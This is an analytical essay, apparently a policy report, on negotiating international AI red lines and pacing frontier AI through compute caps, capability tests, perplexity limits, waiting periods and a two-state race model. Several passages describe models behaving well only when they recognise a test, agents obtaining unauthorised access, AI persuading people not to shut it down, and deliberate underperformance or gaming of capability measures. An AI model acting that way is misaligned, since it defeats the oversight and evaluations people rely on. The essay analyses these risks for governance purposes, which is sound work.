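| Wider access for poorer countries | Yes, if the promise has numbers | Others can count what arrives | States that profit from scarce access or fear misuse |

Biological weapons are the most promising case for agreement. Most states have already renounced them by treaty, and an attack with a contagious agent could easily reach the attacker's own population. Evaluators can measure how much a model would help a novice make such a weapon by giving one group of novices the model and another only the internet, then comparing how well they do on harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty to the real work. The parties would then have to choose a limit on that help.

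That experiment covers only part of the danger. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* notes that AI could also make it possible to design pathogens worse than any found in nature or any that people can develop with current knowledge. Nobody can safely test this by building such a pathogen. A broad ban would also affect legitimate research. According to Fattahi's (2026) summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse.

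A ban on AI control of nuclear launch has more political support. WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, asked UN members in September 2025 for a binding agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and that Guterres backed a ban. The final launch order is easy to define, but it is harder to say whether a president is in control if an AI system reports an incoming attack and recommends a response, and the president has four minutes to decide. No nuclear power would let a rival inspect its command system to find out. The ban would therefore be mostly a promise about intentions, although it would give officers on both sides a reason to object to automation.

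Widely supported limits on AI may achieve little when governments want to cross them, as surveillance shows. In 2021 UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation that called for prohibiting the use of AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, which evidently saw some value in removing them.

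Rules on behaviour are easier to test, but small differences in wording matter. The meaning of the scientists' line on self-copying depends on the word "able". If "able" refers to skill, the line rules out any agent that could copy files and rent a server if given access, which would include many ordinary coding agents. If it refers to opportunity, a developer can comply by keeping the agent away from passwords, payment cards and its own weights.

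The scientists also require human "assistance", whereas the Call's example requires only "explicit human authorization". A company that approved a year of AI-run research in advance would probably comply with the Call's version, but it would break the scientists' version once its staff stopped contributing to the work. Requiring assistance therefore extends a ban on unapproved self-improvement to fully automated AI research.

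Some Chinese experts share the worry behind such a ban. The newsletter aisafetychina reports in *World AI Conference Recap* that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI, warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to a loss of control. But a breach would take place inside companies, where it could be hard for outsiders to detect. METR needed eleven weeks with one company's internal data just to estimate how much AI was speeding up that company's research.

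The Call's shutdown example would prohibit any system that people cannot immediately terminate once they lose control of it. Read strictly, this rules out publishing the weights of a capable model, because no one can switch off copies on thousands of private computers. China's president promotes open-source AI in his speeches, so Beijing would have to give up part of its strategy to accept a prohibition that sounds uncontroversial.

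Proposals to ban superintelligence go furthest. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, which Hinton and Bengio signed, calling for a ban until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for a national ban, and a similar bill was introduced in the US Congress. The main argument for a ban is that it doesn't depend on testing a finished system that may be clever enough to fool its testers.

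Critics reply that no clear threshold separates superintelligence from other advanced AI, and that a ban could drive research underground. The lack of a clear definition is a serious problem because, if developers can recognise superintelligence only by measuring it, they will have built it before the ban applies. Negotiators would have to prohibit something measurable that comes earlier, such as a level of compute or a test score. They would also need a different name for what they prohibit, since Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general and would be unlikely to sign a ban on that.

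### Turning "no loss of human control" into a rule

Almost every government says that people must stay in control of AI, but this can be tested only if "control" refers to something an evaluator can check. At a UN event in September 2026, Bengio said that serious risks arise when a system has a goal its makers did not intend, enough capability to pursue it and an environment that lets it act (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). No accepted test can determine a model's goals, so a rule has to apply mainly to capability and environment.

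One version might read as follows. A developer may run agents above an agreed level of hacking and self-copying ability only if outside evaluators confirm that:

1. an authorised person can stop every running copy within one minute;
2. the agents do not obtain any account, password or computer that the operator did not give them;
3. monitoring raises an alarm within one hour if they try.

The evaluators would order stops at random moments and leave realistic temptations in the agents' way, such as an unguarded password. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 3,000 trials without a failure would put it below about one in 1,000. A company that ran a million such tasks a day could pass that test and still have up to 1,000 failures a day. Showing that it would have fewer than one failure a day would take about three million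 trials without a failure.

OpenAI would have failed this test in July 2026. Its agents obtained access that no one had given them, and the alarm came about six days after the attack had peaked. But OpenAI was still testing the models internally. Many proposals for testing apply only when a developer releases a model, and a rule like that might not have covered the episode.

The calculation also assumes that agents behave the same way in trials as in real use. Fattahi notes that models have begun to distinguish safety tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass all three million trials. Evaluators can make tests more realistic or monitor real use directly, but considerable uncertainty remains. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as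 a research priority, so a treaty with this rule would depend on unfinished science.

There are also ways to lose control that the rule does not cover. Bengio pointed out that an AI system could persuade a person to do what it needs, in which case no one would press the stop button even though it works. A government might hand its tax collection and payments to AI systems and find a few years later that it could not switch them off without disrupting both. The rule also does not specify which humans should be in control, so a dictator whose AI systems obeyed every order would comply with it.

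The rule would still be useful, because its requirements are concrete enough for two governments to negotiate over and neither government gains from agents that its own companies cannot stop. The time limits would be difficult to agree on, since an army or a network defender may want its agents to keep running when communications fail.

### What governments think AI is for

An agreement on positive aims would have to reconcile documents that describe the purpose of AI quite differently. Trump's executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. That July he announced a strategy to "remove red tape and onerous regulation", according to AFP's *China says balance between AI development, security 'urgently requires consensus'* (2025).

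China published its own plan within days. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) described AI as a "new engine of world economic growth" and "a trusted tool for humanity". He also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others", most likely referring to American chip restrictions.

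Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026) notes that China's domestic rules require the output of generative AI to reflect "socialist core values". This affects what Beijing means by control. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati writes that "controllability" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In his speech, Xi also warned of "loss of control", his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. Arcesati thinks he probably meant systems that go wrong, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about AI with unintended goals. An American negotiator and a Chinese one could therefore both endorse "human control" but disagree about what it obliges them to do.

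European documents put more weight on individuals. The EU's AI Act describes AI as a tool for people, "with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being". But European governments also want to depend less on others. The Dutch government lists competitiveness and AI sovereignty as aims of its international strategy, alongside safe and responsible use. France and the Netherlands want to "double down" on European frontier models, according to the Dutch government's *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026). A limit on frontier AI that took effect before Europe caught up would conflict with this goal.

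For many developing countries, the main purpose of AI is growth. The African Union's 2024 strategy is subtitled "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity". Xi's speech was partly an appeal to their governments. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes over five years, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese AI weather-warning system. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, thinks these offers probably matter more to leaders whose countries have no frontier laboratories.

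Promises of this sort are easy to check, because others can count the places. They can also work against the prohibitions, since some ways of widening access, such as publishing model weights, make misuse harder to prevent. The Beijing scientists wanted to stop the most dangerous technologies from spreading while ensuring broad access to the benefits. Doing both would require deciding model by model what is safe to share.

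Everyone in these documents wants AI to make people better off. The conflict is mostly about relative position. The US wants to dominate AI, China wants to prevent any country from putting its own security first, and Europe wants to become self-reliant, but they cannot all succeed. A preamble saying that AI should benefit humanity would be easy to negotiate because it would not address that conflict.

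### Limits without shared aims

Supporters of red lines see this disagreement as a reason to start with prohibitions. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the Call's organisers, told reporters that countries without a common plan for using AI still need to settle on shared limits, according to The Verge Today. Opponents with different goals can still fear the same outcome, as the US and the Soviet Union did with nuclear war.

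GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) makes a more detailed case. It finds the same four dangers in policies from Washington to Abu Dhabi: escalating cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. Its claim that nobody disputes these risks is convincing for biological weapons but less so for cyberattacks and manipulation, because governments practise both, and a state can fear them while wanting to keep the ability to use them. Some of the evidence also comes from voluntary frameworks and draft laws, which show that officials share these worries but not that they would accept the same prohibition.

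The main objection to a list of prohibitions is that it leaves most of the future undecided. Even if every state obeyed the Beijing scientists' five lines for ten years, companies could still automate most office work, and one country could still end up with most of the world's compute. The choice of lines isn't neutral either. Global Partners Digital (2026), a civil society group, wants governments to treat red lines as part of their human rights obligations, which would put surveillance near the top of the list, though the scientists left it out. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, suggests that the choice of lines will remain political even with better verification.

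A defender of red lines could answer that the Chemical Weapons Convention banned some products, subjected some factories to inspection, and left the rest of the industry free to grow, without settling what chemistry is for. That answer seems correct but incomplete. An agreement would be worth having even if it only prevented an engineered pandemic.

The comparison is weaker for frontier AI because general-purpose training can produce dangerous capabilities along with useful ones. A chemical company that gets better at making fertiliser doesn't start making nerve gas by accident, but training that makes a model better at writing software also makes it better at breaking into computers. Safeguards can block some uses of a skill, but several of the scientists' lines forbid the ability itself. To keep to those lines, states would have to do more than prohibit bad conduct. At some point they would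 also have to restrain the general growth of capabilities, at least until developers learned to leave the dangerous ones out.

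## What the agreement would have to say about pace

An agreement to restrain the general growth of capabilities would need a quantity that the parties can measure, a limit on it, and a rule for changing the limit. The open letter of March 2023 had little of this. It applied to systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and its organisers suggested using training computation as a proxy for power. But the letter gave no number and no measurable condition for resuming training, and no major developer paused.

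When company leaders revived the idea in September 2026, they still had not agreed on which quantity to pace. In Leicht and Singer's exchange, Leicht asked whether "paced" development would refer to what models can do, how companies allocate their compute, or how they divide resources between running current models and building new ones. Other proposals would base the pace on text prediction, waiting periods or proof of safety. Each of these would slow only part of AI development.

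### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An inspector can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half speed would perform 10²² operations in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in about four years.

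The most detailed draft treaty on pace, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses these two totals as its thresholds. It proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The drafters, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, think the halt might have to last for decades.

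The upper threshold is low enough to rule out new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models like these. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because no one knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the threshold too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

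Even a cautious cap weakens with time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every *h* months, a fixed cap *C* is worth

*C* × 2^(*t*/*h*)

after *t* months. With *h* = 8, the requirement halves three times in two years. A developer who obeyed the cap throughout could then build a model that would have taken eight times as much compute at the start.

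In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a US research institute, also estimated *h* at roughly eight months for language models, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. After two years, the cap would be worth 28 times as much if *h* is five months and 3.3 times as much if it is 14. The estimate covers models up to 2023, before AI systems did much AI research, so *h* may well be shorter now. If it has fallen to four months, the factor is 64.

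The draft treaty's compute cap shows how fast this erosion can be. R1 took four times the permitted compute, so the compute needed to match it would have to halve twice to fit under the cap. At eight months per halving, a developer could have matched R1 within the cap by about May 2026, only six months after the draft came out.

To hold capabilities steady, the parties would have to halve the cap every *h* months, from 10²⁴ to about 1.25 × 10²³ after two years. They would also have to agree on *h*. A government whose developers were behind would have reason to dispute any estimate of it that relied on another country's companies.

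In their draft, Scher and colleagues instead try to make *h* irrelevant by restricting research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms. If this worked, the cap would keep most of its effect. But restricting research is more intrusive than limiting data centres, and harder to enforce, since a few people with a handful of chips can test a new idea.

A developer could also get around a training cap by moving computation to a stage that the definition doesn't cover. It could have a large existing model write training data for a small new one, or let a finished model work longer on each question. A treaty could count the computation used to produce training data, but inspectors would then have to trace where each dataset came from. It would be harder to restrict how long a finished model works, because the draft deliberately lets people keep running the AI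 they already have.

### Compute spent on AI research

A limit on research compute would slow both the search for better methods and the training of new models. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, proposed such limits in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group had recently published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes an international effort to pace frontier AI as part of a wider policy package. In Plan A, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. The options in the August paper start with US law, which the group thinks could take effect with little preparation, and would become international as early as possible.

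The simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on inference (running finished models). The group sees this as a stopgap until rules that allow some training are ready.

A more lasting option would require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish all code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions, so they would gain little from hiding valuable capabilities work there. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to judge whether a project was about safety.

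A 5% share would be a tenfold cut for a company that now spends half its compute on developing new models, but the amount would grow with the company's total compute. If that total doubled every year and *h* stayed at eight months, the company's research would return to its old effective scale in about 16 months. In practice *h* would probably lengthen, because a lab that runs fewer experiments makes fewer discoveries. This slowdown in discoveries is the measure's main advantage over a cap on training runs. Lifland and colleagues also propose that the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

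A developer might try to disguise AI research as customer use by selling cheap inference to a friendly firm that does the research. The firm would look like an ordinary customer to auditors. If work in the safety share did improve capabilities, publishing it would give the improvement to developers in every other country.

### Tested capability levels

Compute matters mainly because it produces capability, so an agreement could limit capability directly. Evaluators could test each model on many benchmarks and combine the results into one score, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Governments might forbid models above a certain score, or allow the best score to rise by a fixed number of points each year. Lifland and colleagues suggest such an index for monitoring their compute shares, with some benchmarks kept private so that companies cannot train models specifically to do well on them.

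Under a capability limit, a company near the threshold would want its model to look less capable than it is. Keeping test questions private is a good defence against inflated scores, but it wouldn't prevent this. Without knowing the questions, the company could still train its model to give poor answers during tests, or leave out tools that the model would have in real use. Evaluators would need enough access to retrain the model and equip it properly themselves.

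A capability limit also does not restrict research. Researchers could keep discovering better methods while their company stayed below the limit. When the limit rose, the company could apply all of those methods at once, so capabilities would jump.

An agreement that limited the speed of progress would also need a baseline. The best measurement available for any one developer is METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If an agreement made Anthropic halve its current speed, the company would return to its pace of 2024 and most of 2025, going by METR's central estimate. At the ends of METR's range, though, halving would leave Anthropic at 0.55 or 1.45 times that pace. Negotiators couldn't tell whether development under the agreement would be slower or faster than it was in that earlier period.

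### Text prediction

OpenAI's chief scientist wants to measure something more basic than test scores. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most abilities of modern AI come from training a model to predict a very large amount of text, and that developers should therefore compare how well their models predict. Perplexity is the usual measure. For a text of *N* tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes),

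log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ*)

where *p*(*xᵢ*) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of this number. A model that was certain of every token and always right would have a perplexity of 1, and one that always hesitated between two equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, so a limit on capability would be a floor that developers promise not to go below.

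overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, and says he doesn't know what they will be.

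He proposes that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader version of the proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents limits on superintelligence as a way to preserve human control while continuing to build smarter AI. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its two principles. One calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the other would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability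 threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

Downes considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which could stop a developer that failed to show adequate safeguards. The worry is reasonable for the first, because a limit that loosens as confidence grows will be lax if the people whose confidence counts are easily reassured.

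Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it improves when a developer finds a better training method as well as when it uses more chips. A fixed limit on perplexity therefore does not become less effective every *h* months. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

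Comparing companies is harder, because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 1,000, but one splits it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500. Their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.67, so only the second model has crossed a limit of 0.70. The parties could fix this by dividing the total log-loss by the number of characters instead, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that adjustment would be easy. The parties would still need a shared test text that no model had seen in training, and the US and China would have to agree on how much of it was in Chinese.

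Anthropic's chief science officer gave a fuller reply in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but thinks perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

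凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives his evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on the index, 137 to 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

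A perplexity limit slightly beyond GPT-4 would also have left most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 unrestricted. Mowshowitz sees little difference between the two models in the published curve, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later. Except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The same limit would restrict more now, because OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

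Kaplan also objects that developers could make their perplexity look worse with almost no harm to the model. They could do this because perplexity depends on how well-judged a model's confidence is, as well as on whether its answers are correct. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

For example, one model might give the right token a probability of 80% in eight cases out of ten, and in the other two give the right token 40% and a wrong one 60%. It would pick correctly 80% of the time and have a log-perplexity of about 0.36. A second model might give the right token 90% in nine cases out of ten, but only 0.1% in the tenth. It would pick correctly 90% of the time, but its log-perplexity would be higher, at about 0.79. A rule against log-perplexity below 0.70 would therefore stop the first model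 and allow the second. A developer could stay within the limit by training its model to be extremely overconfident in a few rare cases.

Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, although he agrees that a developer could easily manipulate it on purpose. That makes perplexity more useful in an agreement among companies that want the limit to work than in one between rival governments.

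Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give a model unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would keep perplexity but also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Four measures would be harder to fake than one, but they would also give governments more to argue about, particularly when the results conflicted.

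### Waiting periods

A waiting period lets developers train a more capable model but stops them from immediately using it to build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes it among five principles for US legislation, along with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, and a general principle of pacing the frontier. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that individual states could exceed.

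The waiting period is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which people no longer take part in AI development. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an expert agency could lengthen it substantially. It would apply to any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

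This is easier to measure than most of the alternatives, since auditors need only the date training ended and a record of how staff have used the model since. The weak points are the definitions. A company might release a long series of improvements, each too small to trigger the rule, or describe a research task as ordinary software maintenance. Lifland and colleagues, whose own proposals include a similar rule, acknowledge that auditors would have to work out which uses of AI count as automating AI research.

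A short wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose AI research speed doubles every six months as the models improve. Researchers using a model 14 days older than the newest would be about 5% slower. A wait of 60 days would slow them by about 20%, and nine months by about 65%. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a wait of perhaps nine months after a model's training ends.

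Detailed modelling also suggests that the shorter waits would help only modestly. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait on every improvement, however small, starting in January 2027, would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

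Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached similar results for superintelligence, with a 60-day wait delaying it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures don't confirm its assumptions. They also compare the four-month delay with Amodei's own goal, which is much longer. In September, he argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk.

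Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The AI Futures Project estimates that this pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly low. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's research continues, which lets the delayed run start with better methods, and because staff can use existing models in the meantime. The extra time may still be valuable for improving security and alignment before the run begins. But a government that counted the postponement as six weeks of slowdown would greatly overestimate its effect on the pace of development.

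Critics disagree about whether steps this small are worth welcoming. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he ought to stop. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but he calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and thinks Anthropic will gain useful practice. Lifland's view seems more sensible. A company that has never kept its newest model from its researchers will probably run into problems when it first does so, and it would rather find them during a two-week wait than a nine-month one.

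### Proof of safety before each step

All the measures so far are proxies for risk. An agreement could instead let developers advance whenever they showed that the next step was safe. Lifland and colleagues described such a system in August as their best guess at the ideal. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's activities, and the government would cap that danger, for instance at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies would have a reason to use safer methods even if these were ten times less efficient.

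A limit of 1% a month would allow a cumulative risk of about 11% over a year and 21% over two. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Many companies would presumably stay well below the limit much of the time, but several could be taking the risk at once, which would raise the total.

Assessors can't measure such a number directly. They can count failures over many trials of a shutdown test, but they can't repeat a catastrophe to see how often it happens. They would have to judge the company's argument using the company's own evidence, and the company could look for lenient assessors or present only favourable experiments. Lifland and colleagues concede that the approach is vulnerable to incompetent or ill-intentioned governments because the judgements are subjective.

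By December the AI Futures Project was arguing that proof of safety was the wrong way to pace AI for now, but Amodei leans towards that approach. He would let the government block the training or use of models that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined procedure that guarded against arbitrary decisions. He would rather block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities than cap research compute. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects its judgement calls to be contested, because risk assessment is in a poor state.

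How much this rule slows development depends almost entirely on the standard of proof. Development won't slow if assessors accept a company's best efforts, but it might stop for a long time if they require strong evidence. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that continuing would be safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. He would rather cap research compute, because limits on individual models let better methods accumulate. He expects that if China then stole those methods, the restraint would probably end suddenly.

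### Changing the limit

The proposals differ as much in how their limits would change as in what they measure.

| Proposal | What it limits | Level | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, draft agreement | Training runs, and research towards superintelligence | 10²⁴ FLOP per run, with approval needed above 10²² | The parties could revise the thresholds; the halt lasts until superintelligence can be built safely |
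| Lifland and colleagues, compute shares | Compute for anything except customers and published safety work | About 5% of a company's total | Government measurements of capability |
| Lifland and colleagues, older models | Models that companies use to automate AI research | Models that finished training about nine months earlier | The permitted capability rises as newer models age |
| Amodei, waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days | An agency could lengthen it |
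| Pachocki, common limits | Perplexity and other measurements | Not yet set | A concrete advance in understanding and monitoring AI |

These rules matter most when the parties can't agree on what to do next, which would probably happen often between the US and China. Under a fixed compute cap, capabilities would keep growing during a deadlock, because developers get more capability from the same compute every month. Under Pachocki's limits, if the parties disagreed about whether developers had reached the milestone, developers would have to stay at their current level, at least on the measures in the agreement. With a waiting period, development would continue at the slower speed.

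A government that feared falling behind would prefer a cap that loosened automatically, while one that feared losing control would want development to stop unless everyone agreed to continue. Negotiators could compromise by agreeing on a schedule. For example, the limit might loosen by a fixed amount each year unless both governments objected, or stay in place unless both approved a change. The choice between these defaults could easily affect the pace of AI more than the initial limit.

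The drafters also disagree about how long restraint has to last. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks the slowdown has to last many years, much longer than the US lead over China. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international deal such as Plan A. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

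### What a slowdown would cost

The main drawback of slowing AI is that people would have to wait longer for its benefits. In September, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei still wants development to slow down, but he rejects a halt, partly because of benefits like these and partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

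Scher and colleagues accept that their halt would give up valuable capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they argue that the danger is much larger. They say many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and that governments strictly regulate nuclear power and other industries to prevent risks hundreds of times less likely. The 10% is a judgement on which experts disagree. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, so most gave a lower chance.

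A rough calculation shows why people who disagree about the risk of extinction also disagree about pace. Around 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, and slowing development by a year delayed this by a full year, the slowdown would lead to 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the slowdown would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10%, and that an extra year of safety research would reduce it to 9%, should therefore favor the slowdown. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should oppose it, because even removing all of that risk would not be enough.

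The calculation probably overstates the harm to patients. New drugs have to pass clinical trials, which take years however quickly AI designs them, and doctors and scientists could keep using the models they already had. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current AI applications they consider safe. Lifland and colleagues would require companies to devote 70% of their compute to customers, which might make existing AI cheaper and easier to get. Patients would mainly lose discoveries that require a more capable model. That loss could be substantial if a modest improvement in models would make a difficult disease treatable.

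It may also overstate the value of the extra time. A year of slowdown lowers the risk only if researchers learn something that makes later systems safer, or if governments prepare for them. This is a good reason to prefer rules that commit resources to safety work, such as a 25% share of compute, over rules that only postpone a training run. It also favours slowing down late. If Amodei is right that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, a month of delay is worth more once strong models exist, provided that developers can still control them.

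## When rivals would hold back and when they would race

Even a government that thinks slowing down is worthwhile may keep going if it expects a rival to race ahead. Whether that is a mistake depends mostly on how dangerous the race is and on how much time the government would have to respond if it held back and its rival did not.

### A game with two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to hold back or race. The gains from advanced AI are worth 1 in total, and a catastrophe leaves both states with 0. If both hold back, they split the gains equally but still face a 5% risk of catastrophe, so each expects 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. If one state races alone, it wins 90% of the gains, but the risk of catastrophe is *p*, so it expects 0.9(1 − *p*) and its rival expects 0.1(1 − *p*).

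Racing alone is better than mutual restraint when

0.9(1 − *p*) > 0.475

which is true if *p* is below about 47%. A government that puts the risk at 20% expects 0.72 from racing alone, so it would be tempted to cheat even if it were sure that its rival would not. A government that puts the risk at 60% expects only 0.36. It would rather keep an agreement, as long as its rival keeps it too.

If both states race, they split the gains again, but the risk is probably higher because both are hurrying. The assumed risk in the table is 10 percentage points higher than when one state races alone.

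| The state | Its rival | Expected gain if *p* is 20% | Expected gain if *p* is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Races | Holds back | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Races | Races | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Holds back | Races | 0.08 | 0.04 |

At a 20% risk, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would gain by holding back together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At a 60% risk, each state does best by copying its rival, which makes the game a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual racing, because a state that stopped alone would see its payoff drop from 0.15 to 0.04.

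These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that a government's incentive to race depends on what it and its rival believe about the risk. If one government thinks the risk is 20% and the other thinks it is 60%, the first will race, and the second will race too once it realises this. A shared scientific assessment could therefore change what governments do without binding any of them.

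The risk also determines how sure a government must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. At a 60% risk, it should hold back if it sees at least a 49% chance that the rival will too. At a 50% risk, close to the threshold, that chance would need to be at least 86%, and at an 80% risk, only 9%. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact can work without trust if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. That seems right, but the confidence required could be anything from slight to near certainty, depending on the risk.

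Losing the race is almost as bad as a catastrophe in this game, since a state that holds back alone gets at most a tenth of the gains. Suppose each state also values its own survival at 1, as much as all the gains from AI. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425 and racing alone is worth 1.9(1 − *p*), so the threshold for holding back falls from 47% to 25%. A government that found second place acceptable would therefore hold back at a much lower risk.

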